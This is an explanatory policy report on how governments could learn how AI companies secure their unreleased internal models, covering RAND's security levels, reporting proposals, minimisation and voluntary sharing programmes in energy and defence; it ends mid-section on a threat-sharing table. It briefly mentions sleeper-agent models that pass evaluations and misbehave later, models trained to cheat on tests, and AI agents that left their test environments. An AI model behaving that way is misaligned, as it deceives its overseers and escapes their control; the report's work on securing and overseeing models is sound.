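# Sharing information with government about how AI companies secure their internal models

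## What the government would be monitoring, and why

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run those models inside the company before customers can use them, and never release some of them. An internal model is one that a company holds or uses in-house and has not released. The term also covers versions of released models that the company runs with fewer safeguards. Anyone can study a released model by using it, but outsiders learn mostly what a company chooses to disclose about its internal models, including how well it protects them against theft, sabotage and its own staff. Proposals for government monitoring respond to this lack of information.

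Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that must report on such use, says OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch in 2023. Delaney and colleagues think the period has since shortened, but their evidence is thin. An outside evaluator had GPT-5 for three weeks before release, which shows only that the internal period lasted at least that long. The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems, and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. Because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, Anthropic offered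 it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work.

Internal models include more than products awaiting release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay by a co-author of the Delaney guide, lists several other kinds. Companies build models for their own research and monitoring that they don't plan to sell. They keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards, for safety testing. They also train "model organisms", which are models with deliberately bad habits such as cheating on tests, to study those habits. Many of these models may never go through the evaluations that precede a launch. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that an internal model can have permissions no customer's model would get, such as reading proprietary code and starting training runs. A thief, or an employee who misused such a model, could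 therefore gain more than the published product offers.

### Security measures and the five levels

Security measures are the technical, physical and personnel protections that a company places around its models. Most of them guard the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can use the model without paying to train it. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the non-profit research organisation RAND, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would also need the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret, and the weights may reveal it.

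A company can store model weights in encrypted form, keep them on a few central servers and forbid copies on laptops. It can limit who may access those servers and through what software, and a stricter company requires two people to approve a sensitive action. It can also vet staff through background checks, monitoring and programmes to spot employees who might commit theft or sabotage.

Network limits work because model weights run to terabytes. If the only cable out of a secure room carries one megabit per second, a single terabyte takes about three months to leave. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for a physical limit of this kind because it would still hold after other defences had failed. Test environments are sealed systems that contain the model itself, so that its actions cannot reach anything outside while companies evaluate it or let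 it run experiments.

RAND arranged such measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, after interviewing about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
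| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted software for reaching the weights, approval by several people, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights in use, occasional integrity tests of employees |
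| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

Anyone who used RAND's security levels for monitoring would be relying on judgement, and two competent assessors could place the same company at different levels. RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely thwart" the attackers for that level (most of them, at SL2 and SL4), but claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" do so. RAND's experts agreed closely on the two lowest levels and much less on the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND described its lists of measures as calibration for security teams and said they were not meant as a compliance standard.

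In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the AI companies, published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026. It aims to make SL5 reachable by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Because buildings and chips take years to design, the draft focuses on the work companies would have to start now.

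Estimates of where companies actually stand have moved little.

- In February 2024 Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, put most of them between SL2 and SL3 in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, and called this an informed guess.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) was harsher: no company met SL3.
- Lisa Thiergart, in an undated talk, *Security*, judged that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Thiergart noted that none of this is public.
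- The most recent estimate, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, is "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with some SL4 measures at Anthropic, such as letting only approved programs run.

SL3 is therefore the best current guess, and at SL3 a company has no reliable defence against a state.

Two incidents in 2026 make even that look generous. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a third-party contractor, which helped the group get in, according to Fortune (2026). Harjas's *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (2026) recounts how the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts. Neither report describes a theft of weights, and RAND's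 levels measure protection against such theft. The forum users could run Mythos Preview but are not known to have copied it. Still, a company at SL3 should withstand insiders, and both groups got in through contractors' or employees' accounts.

The companies' own statements are not enough to establish how they secure their internal models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels, then explains that it means RAND's goals and principles rather than the concrete measures. A reader cannot tell from this which measures the developer has in place.

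A security level, even an accurate one, would not cover everything a government might want to know. RAND limited its scale to the theft or copying of weights and left out sabotage. Know-how also needs separate treatment, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a parallel five-level scale for the methods behind a model, some of which a person could give away in a short conversation. A scale based on theft also has little to do with containing the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, left their test environments, Reuters reported in December 2026. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

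### Three flows of information

Talk of "information sharing" between AI companies and governments can mean any of three things.

Threat intelligence goes from government to companies. In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and two other US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), warned in a joint cybersecurity advisory that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The advisory describes distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, and recommends countermeasures. The agencies published it without restriction. It gave companies information about their attackers but gave the government no new information about any company's defences.

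Capability testing gives government staff access to a model so they can find out what it can do. Anthropic let government organisations test Mythos Preview for risks including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with developers. The NSA's director also designates models based on their capabilities, under an executive order of June 2026. An agency can learn from a capability test exactly how dangerous a model is without learning who has access to the server room.

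A security report is a company's account to government of its security measures, their tested weaknesses and its incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers describe their security programmes publicly in outline and share details with a designated agency on request. Sharing on request works only if the agency knows there is something to ask about, and with internal models it often will not.

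The three flows rely on many of the same arrangements. Governments classify their most sensitive intelligence about foreign hackers, and the law lets only approved people see it. A personnel clearance is the government's approval for a person to see classified information up to a stated level. Company security staff need clearances to hear a classified warning, and officials may need them to read a security report if the government classifies it. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) lets firms in one sector exchange threat information with each other and with government. An ISAC for AI would mainly carry warnings, but the trust and secure channels it built could also be used for security reports.

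The information flows can also improve one another. If an intelligence agency already knows which companies use a certain type of server, it can warn them sooner when it learns of a foreign plan to attack that type.

### The case for visibility

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that Chinese hackers who target internal models could end up knowing more about advanced American AI than US national security leaders do. Officials might then first learn of a powerful model after someone had stolen it and used it against them.

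Kwon and Casper explain why the government would not learn about internal models by default. Released models lead to user complaints, press coverage and independent research that no company controls, while internal models produce no such signals. Regulators of other dangerous technologies do not wait for these signals. US nuclear inspectors work inside the plants, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

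The Cipher Brief article's case for a risk of theft rests mostly on China's motive and general ability. A stolen internal model could strengthen China's military and its hacking, and Chinese developers could distil it into smaller, cheaper models. The security firm CrowdStrike recorded a 150% rise in China-related cyber activity in 2024. The article's examples from AI companies are smaller in scale. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and saw details of system designs, and in 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. RAND counted one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. None of these incidents is a known theft of an internal model by a state. RAND cautions against taking comfort from that, because many national security experts told its researchers that most top-level state attacks they knew of never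 became public.

Sabotage would be harder to notice than theft. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that look harmless in evaluations and misbehave later, and the article warns that China could plant something similar in models bound for American infrastructure or defence. An internal model would be a good target because companies use such models to help build their successors. Delaney and colleagues describe how an insider could corrupt the training data or automated graders that shape the next generation of models, with effects that compound.

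Insiders appear in every version of the argument. RAND's experts disagreed about a good deal but agreed that insiders were a significant danger. Delaney and colleagues think internal models worsen the problem, because they are worth stealing and because a malicious employee can use them to do much more harm. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private background checks can suffice for SL5 or whether companies will need government help. A government would struggle to judge what help to give without knowing what vetting a company already does.

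Companies have good commercial reasons to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4. But Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, so a company that paid for it would fall behind rivals that did not. The public bears most of the remaining risk, and without reports its representatives cannot see how large that risk is.

Several papers support some form of government visibility into internal AI systems, but with different aims. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, recommends that the US government expand its evaluations of these systems and give the industry intelligence support. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), proposes that companies share information about the capabilities and safety measures of internal systems with relevant agencies, and suggests giving them access to energy and better security from the state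 in return. The 2025 paper that placed every company below SL3 would legally require companies to tell the government how they protect weights and training. Stix and colleagues worry mainly about loss of control over AI and hidden concentrations of power, and less about foreign theft, so a security report designed around theft would address only part of their concern.

### Doubts

Delaney and colleagues favour detailed reporting, but acknowledge in a footnote that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a released one, and may be harder. RAND's analysis supports them. A company can isolate an internal model much more thoroughly than one that must stay online around the clock to serve customers. The distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026 also relied on sending questions to models that customers could use, which isn't possible with a model that has no customers.

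This point weakens any claim that internal models are uniquely exposed. It doesn't weaken the claim that they are worth more to a thief, or address the risk from insiders, who are already inside the company's defenses. It therefore makes sense for a government to ask about internal and released models together, and to make sure that a company's answers cover both.

The other doubt is about the reports themselves, since a full account of a company's defences is also a guide to defeating them. RAND's SL4 measures include treating the details of the weight security system as sensitive, and Delaney and colleagues warn that a published description of insider safeguards could give malicious insiders a roadmap. Each new recipient adds another place from which such a document can leak. Access to a model spread in a similar way in the Mythos Preview incident, when Anthropic gave access to a contractor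 and outsiders gained it through the contractor.

Governments also have a poor record of protecting sensitive information. Ladish recalls that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including security clearance forms in which applicants list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. RAND's list of severe breaches includes several US intelligence agencies. RAND adds that companies face a much harder task in countries whose intelligence services have a history of running domestic operations. In such a country, a company that reported its security measures to the government would be giving them to a possible intruder.

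The harm from a leak depends on what the document contains. A foreign intelligence service would gain little from learning only that a company is at SL3, since outsiders already guess as much. It would gain much more from a list of unfixed weaknesses found in last month's tests, which is also what an official would most need to see.

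## Deciding what companies should report

A security report should include any information that could change what the government does next. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, call this "decision-relevant information". They expect officials who receive a report to consult specialists, question the company further, order more tests or recommend new standards.

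Reports on model security can inform specific decisions about how the government should help companies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, recommends that the US government offer AI companies staff vetting, intelligence about attackers, technical standards and tests of their defences by government hackers. Knowing how many people handle model weights without a completed background check would help the government decide whether to offer vetting, and knowing that a company had failed a security test would help it decide whether to send testers from the NSA. Companies needn't report the number of blocked login attempts, because it would probably be enormous and wouldn't help with any of these decisions.

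Asking companies for too much information can also do harm. Mitch and colleagues warn that a security team given more information than it can process may miss what would have helped it stop an attack. They are writing about companies' teams, but the government office that reads the reports could be just as overloaded. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggested a staff of one policy manager and two experts.

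### Strategic, operational and tactical information

Mitch and colleagues sort security information into three levels. Strategic information covers long-term risks and investments, and is useful to executives. Operational information covers particular campaigns and weaknesses, and helps managers and analysts plan defences. Tactical information is time-sensitive detail that security teams act on immediately. They also separate data about attackers from data about defenders.

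| Level | About attackers | About defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | An assessment of new threats to AI systems | A company's plan to invest in a data centre abroad |
| Operational | A profile of a hacking group and its methods | Weaknesses in model training that a security exercise revealed |
| Tactical | Internet addresses and malware linked to an intrusion | The configuration of a company's security tools |

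Governments would supply much of the data about attackers, although companies can add what they see when someone attacks them. A security report consists mainly of data about defenders, and an official deciding whether a company needs help can usually rely on strategic and operational data. Tactical data about defenders goes out of date quickly and is the most useful to a thief. Officials have little reason to collect it outside an emergency.

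One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too few assessments that could guide executives. Companies would make the same mistake if they filled their quarterly reports to the government with configuration settings.

### When a company should report

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for companies that report on internal models under California law, New York law or the EU's code of practice, all of which leave companies much discretion over what their reports contain. A company following the guide asks itself three questions.

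1. **Is the system in scope?** It is if it poses a higher risk than anything the company has released. It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. Adding one tool or fixing a bug does not bring a system into scope.
2. **Does the last safety case still hold?** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If the company has none, it writes one. If the risk has risen, or a serious incident has taken the company by surprise, it has 14 days to send an update. The update is comprehensive if the old argument has largely failed and targeted if only part of it has.
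3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, the company sends a quarterly report even if little has changed, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

The scope test works for misuse but fits theft poorly. Suppose a company releases its best model. The copy its staff use is then no riskier than the public product, so it drops out of scope, but a thief would want the weights about as much as before. The company could double the number of people with access to those weights without having to report it under this test.

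*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, whether or not customers can also use it. A security report could go further and cover every model whose theft would matter.

Charnock and colleagues propose a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They note that reports tied to changes rely on companies to monitor themselves, and that frequent changes might tempt companies to rush, while a fixed schedule is easier to enforce. The fixed schedule matters more for security, because an official will notice if a quarterly report is missing but cannot notice a missing report about a change that only the company knows of.

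### Evidence about insiders

Delaney and colleagues organise the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, and apply the scheme both to models that misbehave on their own and to malicious insiders.

An insider's means of doing harm include their own skills and any help they get from an internal model. The company would therefore report how much more its internal models help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks than public models do, and whether the internal models refuse harmful requests from staff.

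On motive, a company would summarise its background checks for high-risk roles and explain how it identifies and handles people whose behaviour raises concerns. It would also report how many people it had flagged, as far as employment and privacy law allow, and list violations of security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm.

Opportunity has the longest list:

- the approximate number of employees and contractors at each tier of access, with separate tiers for using a model, training it further and reaching its weights (including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable)
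- the number of people who can use versions with reduced safeguards
- how the company logs and monitors use, and which actions need approval from several people
- the results of penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, including tests where an insider works with a foreign intelligence service
- any security breaches and the company's response

This evidence varies in strength. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of means to weaken as models improve. They also think even the best vetting cannot remove the risk from insiders, because foreign agents are hard to catch. They quote Anthropic's February 2026 statement that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had made. If vetting is unreliable, the number of people with access is one of the most informative figures in a company's report, because each additional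 person adds some risk that vetting cannot remove.

Because these details could help a malicious insider, the guide puts all of them in a confidential annex for the regulator, much as companies keep penetration tests private. It keeps the part on misbehaving models separate because companies can more safely summarise that part in public. Delaney and colleagues add that when companies decide what to redact from a public summary, they should consider that a misbehaving AI system might read the summary.

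The guide mostly leaves out theft by outsiders, unless they work with an insider. A government worried about foreign hackers would have to add its own questions about encryption, network limits, software updates and suppliers.

### What other proposals would collect

Kolt and colleagues cover many of those questions. In their scheme, a company would give the government a list of known vulnerabilities in the software and hardware it uses to build models, its reasons for using vulnerable products, the names of its cloud providers, and the locations of the data centres where it trains models. Only the government would receive this information. The government, other AI developers and independent experts would all receive the results of penetration tests, complete reports of breaches and leaks, and descriptions of encryption, access controls and software updates.

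Sharing information that widely is hard to justify for internal models. A complete breach report could show a competitor, or a spy inside the competitor, how to get into a company's systems. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing company names from damaging reports, but they concede that readers may still be able to infer the developer from the details. Readers often would, because there are so few companies at the frontier.

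The UK proposal by Mulani and Whittlestone was meant instead to give the government advance notice of new capabilities so it could prepare. Companies would voluntarily report the results of capability tests and the amount, type and location of their computing power. The first report would ideally arrive a month before training began, and another a month before release. None of these items covers how well a company protects its weights.

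Charnock and colleagues list 15 or so possible disclosures about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. One is the approximate number of employees with access to internal models. It is missing from the four that they would put first, which are:

- the worrying behaviour that a company watches for, and its planned responses
- how far internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
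- the safety measures in place
- the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews

The proportion of changes that an expert reviews is worth including in a security report. Expert review is one defence against sabotage of training, and the percentage alone would be of little use to an attacker.

### Missing standards

Two companies can honestly answer the same question in ways that an official cannot compare. Mitch and colleagues checked each of the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 against five existing sets of security standards and guidance, including the main US government catalogue of security controls and the payment card industry's rules. Several measures had no explicit standard. The most critical gaps included monitoring how people and software interact with the weights, vetting investors, and having the company's own testers try to steal the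 weights.

Companies have filled the gaps in different ways. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on at least six sources between them, according to Mitch and colleagues. Published policies are also often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. The best policy scored 34% and the median was 18%. Most companies avoided firm commitments on important actions by using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

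Even a request for a plain number, such as how many people can read the weights, can produce misleading answers if it doesn't define who counts. RAND notes that code which returns one weight at a time can run repeatedly until it has returned them all. An engineer who can run the model with any loss function they choose (the formula that scores a model's errors) can also extract the weights. One company might count only the five people who can open the file. Another might include everyone with an indirect route, report fifty, and look ten times worse for having counted more carefully.

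Official definitions will take some time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its catalogue of controls for AI, and one of the planned documents is for AI developers. In October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for organisations that use predictive models, but no draft of the document for developers. (An executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI.) California already takes companies' summaries of internal risk through an online portal, but the portal's public page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, doesn't list security items to include.

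A government that wants comparable answers soon will therefore have to write definitions into its own form. RAND's descriptions are a reasonable starting point, though RAND did not intend them as a compliance standard. Companies' answers could later help officials write such a standard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines this approach, in which companies first describe their protections and the government tightens requirements as models become more capable.

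### Minimisation

Minimisation means collecting no more detail than a decision requires. An official deciding whether to send a test team needs to know that the last testers managed to copy the weights, but not how they did it, which is what a thief would most like to learn. Many items can be split this way, but the government loses some information each time.

| Detail that stays with the company | What the company reports | What the government loses |
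|---|---|---|
| Names of people who can reach the weights | Numbers of employees and contractors | The chance to check names against counterintelligence files |
| Names of products with unfixed flaws | Number, severity and age of overdue fixes | The chance to warn the company when hackers start to exploit one of those products |
| The rules that set off alarms | Share of test attacks that the company noticed | A basis for judging whether it would notice a different kind of attack |
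| The route testers took to the weights | Whether they succeeded | The chance to find the same weakness at other companies |

Losing details about products and routes is the most serious loss, because the government may be the only body that hears from every company. If three companies had the same unfixed flaw, each would know only about its own. As a compromise, companies could keep these details ready and hand them over when an official has a specific reason to ask, such as a warning about a particular product. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest giving general summaries to the public and sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders.

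They also distinguish between kinds of safety measure. A company can usually describe how it trains a model to behave well without exposing a weakness. Describing the monitoring that catches misuse is more dangerous, because it can show people what the monitoring would miss.

A company could also use minimisation to hide embarrassing facts by claiming that they would help a thief. Delaney and colleagues want companies to explain each omission, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether the company withheld something or never checked it.

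In a recent pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could redact or anonymise anything about themselves before publication, and METR pointed out a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. With this selective disclosure, readers learned a good deal about the industry but little about which company had the weakest safeguards. A government would need to know that to decide where to send help, so its own copy of a report should at least name the company.

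### A sample quarterly return

Larkfield is an invented AI company. Its return covers every model it holds, whether internal, released or retired, and fits on one page.

| Item | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| People who can read weights directly | 9 employees | 11 employees, 3 contractors |
| Of these, people with a completed background check | 9 of 9 | 12 of 14 |
| Production fixes not installed within 21 days of release | 11 of 225, oldest 35 days | 6 of 240, oldest 48 days |
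| Testers' attempts to copy weights out | 2 attempts, 0 succeeded, 2 noticed | 5 attempts, 1 succeeded, 3 noticed |
| Training changes that a human expert reviewed | 91% | 74% |
| Staff violations of security rules | 8 | 23 |
| Confirmed intrusions | 0 | 1, no known access to weights |
| Test of an insider with foreign state support | Not done, no qualified team | Not done, no qualified team |

An official could see that Larkfield falls short of SL3, because 14 people there can read the weights directly, and at that level RAND would not let even authorised users do so. Larkfield also exceeds the 21 days RAND gives as an example for production systems at SL2. Its oldest missing fix has waited 48 days, longer than the month RAND allows for difficult cases at SL1.

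The government could respond to two of the entries by offering help. Two people can read the weights without a completed background check, and three contractors gained access in the same quarter. The return does not show whether the two are contractors, but the government could find out with a phone call and offer to vet them. Larkfield also has nobody qualified to play an insider backed by a foreign state. Mitch and colleagues recommend government testers for this work because they can draw on classified knowledge of how foreign attackers operate.

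The figures for overdue fixes are harder to interpret because they don't show which systems are affected. The overdue share fell from 4.9% to 2.5%, but the six fixes still overdue could be on the servers that hold the weights or on a system for booking meeting rooms. Larkfield could report the two kinds of system separately without giving a thief much help, so the form should require it.

The test results don't show that Larkfield's defences have weakened, even though they look worse than last quarter's. If every attempt had a one-in-five chance of success in both quarters, two attempts would both fail 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). With one success in five similar attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from below 1% to about 72%. More importantly, the official cannot tell whether Larkfield noticed the successful attempt. If it didn't, a real thief could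 have taken the weights without anyone knowing. Larkfield could report this in one more box on the form without revealing the route.

The official should welcome the rise from two attempts to five. Kolt and colleagues warn that companies may test less if they have to report the results, as do Mulani and Whittlestone. A company that ran no tests would have no failures to report, so the form has to show how many attempts were made as well as how many succeeded.

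The share of training changes reviewed by humans fell by 17 percentage points, which creates more opportunity for sabotage, though the unreviewed changes may have been trivial. Recorded staff violations nearly tripled. Employees may have become careless, or Larkfield may have started recording violations it used to miss. The return doesn't show which explanation is right, so the official would have to ask.

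The absence of any known theft is weak evidence of safety. Larkfield noticed three of its testers' five attempts. If it were equally good at noticing real thieves, a single theft would have a 40% chance of going unnoticed, and the return would look the same as if no theft had happened. Hackers working for a leading state would probably be harder to notice than the testers were.

A foreign intelligence service that obtained this page would learn that three contractors can read Larkfield's weights and that testers recently got past its defences. It would not learn the contractors' names or how the testers got in, but it would know that Larkfield's contractors were worth approaching, so even a return this short needs protection.

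## Learning from voluntary sharing in energy, defence and other sectors

A company could choose to send the government a return like Larkfield's even if no law required it. American electricity companies have shared security information voluntarily since at least 1999, and defence contractors have their own programme. Both arrangements have grown, but a government service open to every industry lost about two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024. Comparing the three gives some idea of what AI companies would want in exchange for their information, although none collects exactly what a security report would contain.

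### Sensors on electricity companies' networks

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) monitors the computer networks of American electricity companies for signs of hackers, including those working for foreign states. It is a partnership between the Department of Energy and the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC). The programme works in four steps, according to E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) and *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* (Ball, 2025), testimony to Congress by E-ISAC's chief executive.

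1. A company pays a fee and installs a device that collects data from its ordinary computer network.
2. Analysts at E-ISAC and the Department of Energy's national laboratories study the data from all participants. They draw on what the government knows about hackers, some of which is classified.
3. The analysts warn participants about the threats they find, and help them interpret the evidence and respond.
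4. E-ISAC passes technical signs of the attacks on to electricity companies that don't have a device.

The company still owns its data. It also doesn't have to decide whether each odd event is worth reporting, because the device collects the data automatically.

At first CRISP mainly reached companies that could afford it. Behr (2016), in *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*, reported that several dozen large utilities serving three-quarters of the American population had joined. More than a thousand smaller ones lacked the money or technical skills to take part fully. In 2018 the Department of Energy began subsidising some of them, at a cost of about $3 million a year. Ball argues for the subsidy on the grounds that some small rural utilities supply power to sites that matter for national defence. CRISP's participants now serve more than 90% of US electricity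 customers.

The best evidence that CRISP works is its early warning about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that breaks into American infrastructure and stays hidden so that it can disrupt services later. According to Ball, CRISP began reporting on the group to its participants and the Department of Energy in October 2022, about seven months before Microsoft and CISA warned the public in May 2023. However, Ball was asking Congress to fund the programme, and did not say how many intrusions the early warning had stopped. Ball also testified that no known cyberattack had ever cut off power in North America, but we cannot tell how much CRISP contributed to this.

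E&E News' *Grid's 'town crier' separates cyber signal from noise* reports that CRISP, part of E-ISAC's work, concerned some utilities. It describes CRISP as one of the few government-linked programmes that actively scan private American networks.

### Free help for defence contractors

Companies join the Defense Department's programme for its contractors, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program, by signing a standard framework agreement with the government. Under US federal regulations in the eCFR, the two sides agree to share cybersecurity information regularly and "to the greatest extent possible".

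The department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) handles the exchange. A contractor that finds a suspicious file can upload it to DC3, receive an automated analysis, and get free forensic help. DC3 then sends the signs of the attack to other members without naming the contractor, unless the contractor has waived its anonymity. Members also receive information from government sources, including classified intelligence that DC3 has downgraded so that more people can see it.

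Kalka, the official who runs the programme, says in *Securing the Defense Ecosystem* that it has more than 1,300 member companies. In the 2025 financial year, DC3 sent out 1,260 threat reports and similar products, along with 131,000 indicators of compromise (technical signs of an attack, such as malicious internet addresses). Since the programme began, DC3 has given members more than 110,000 hours of free forensic and malware analysis. Kalka also says that 95% of DC3's threat data is not available commercially.

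These figures measure what DC3 provides. It is harder to find out what its work has prevented, and the one estimate of savings is unconvincing. In a related scheme, outside researchers report flaws in contractors' systems, and 128 of those flaws were fixed or reduced in 2025. Kalka puts the savings at about $1.3 billion, which is 128 times $10.22 million, the average cost of a data breach that year. The estimate therefore assumes that every flaw would otherwise have led to a breach of average cost, but most flaws never lead to a breach.

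Demand for membership is better evidence that contractors find the programme useful, but growth since 2024 could reflect wider eligibility as much as the programme's merits. Until April 2024 only contractors with clearances could join. The department then opened the programme to all contractors that store or process sensitive defence information, according to slides by DC3. In 2026, after a brief pause in admissions, Kalka told ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, that the programme was looking for more members.

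DC3 also helps contractors find their own weaknesses. Another set of DC3 slides describes one free service in which a company spends up to eight hours with a facilitator, in person or online, comparing its defences with NIST standards. The company then receives a written report and a debriefing from an analyst, which is the closest these programmes come to a security report.

Some of the reporting is compulsory. Most Defense Department contracts require a company to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it if the incident affects sensitive defence information, the systems that hold it, or the company's ability to do critical work. The company must also preserve the affected drives and other media for 90 days in case the department asks for them. Compulsory and voluntary reports both go to DC3, so a contractor that suffers a serious incident will deal with that office whether or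 not it has joined the programme.

### An established ISAC

E-ISAC has existed since 1999 and serves more than 1,900 member and partner organisations. Its members account for over 85% of the electricity meters in North America. They can report anything from a phishing email to a drone over a substation, and E-ISAC's list of what to share includes security incidents involving insiders. Staff answer the phone around the clock. Members can also post on E-ISAC's secure website, by name or anonymously, and E-ISAC removes identifying details before sharing a report more widely unless the member agrees otherwise.

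In return, members receive information about their own security as well as about attackers. E-ISAC uses public search tools to find outdated software and insecure settings that anyone on the internet could see, and an analyst checks the results before sending them to the company. Members that submit records of physical security incidents every week or month receive a comparison with other companies and an assessment of their risks.

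E-ISAC is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces the industry's mandatory security standards. A company might reasonably fear that anything it told E-ISAC would reach NERC's inspectors. E-ISAC therefore keeps its work separate from enforcement and conducts no compliance reviews. Members must still file any reports the rules require.

This separation has not satisfied everyone. One critic told E&E News that E-ISAC "could be much, much more" if it were outside NERC and called it "notoriously inefficient". The size of the membership suggests that most companies accept the arrangement, but Ball does not say how many members contribute information and how many only read what others share.

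ISACs in general have a weaker record. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of IT staff in North America and the United Kingdom whose organisations used threat intelligence. Only 17% named ISACs or similar bodies as their primary source, and 15 to 18% named a government sharing programme, so at least 65% relied mainly on something else. The survey is old, however, and a company can value a source that isn't its main one.

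### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to meet the requirements of the 2015 Sharing Act. Participants' computers exchange indicators in real time, in a standard format and free of charge. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

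| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

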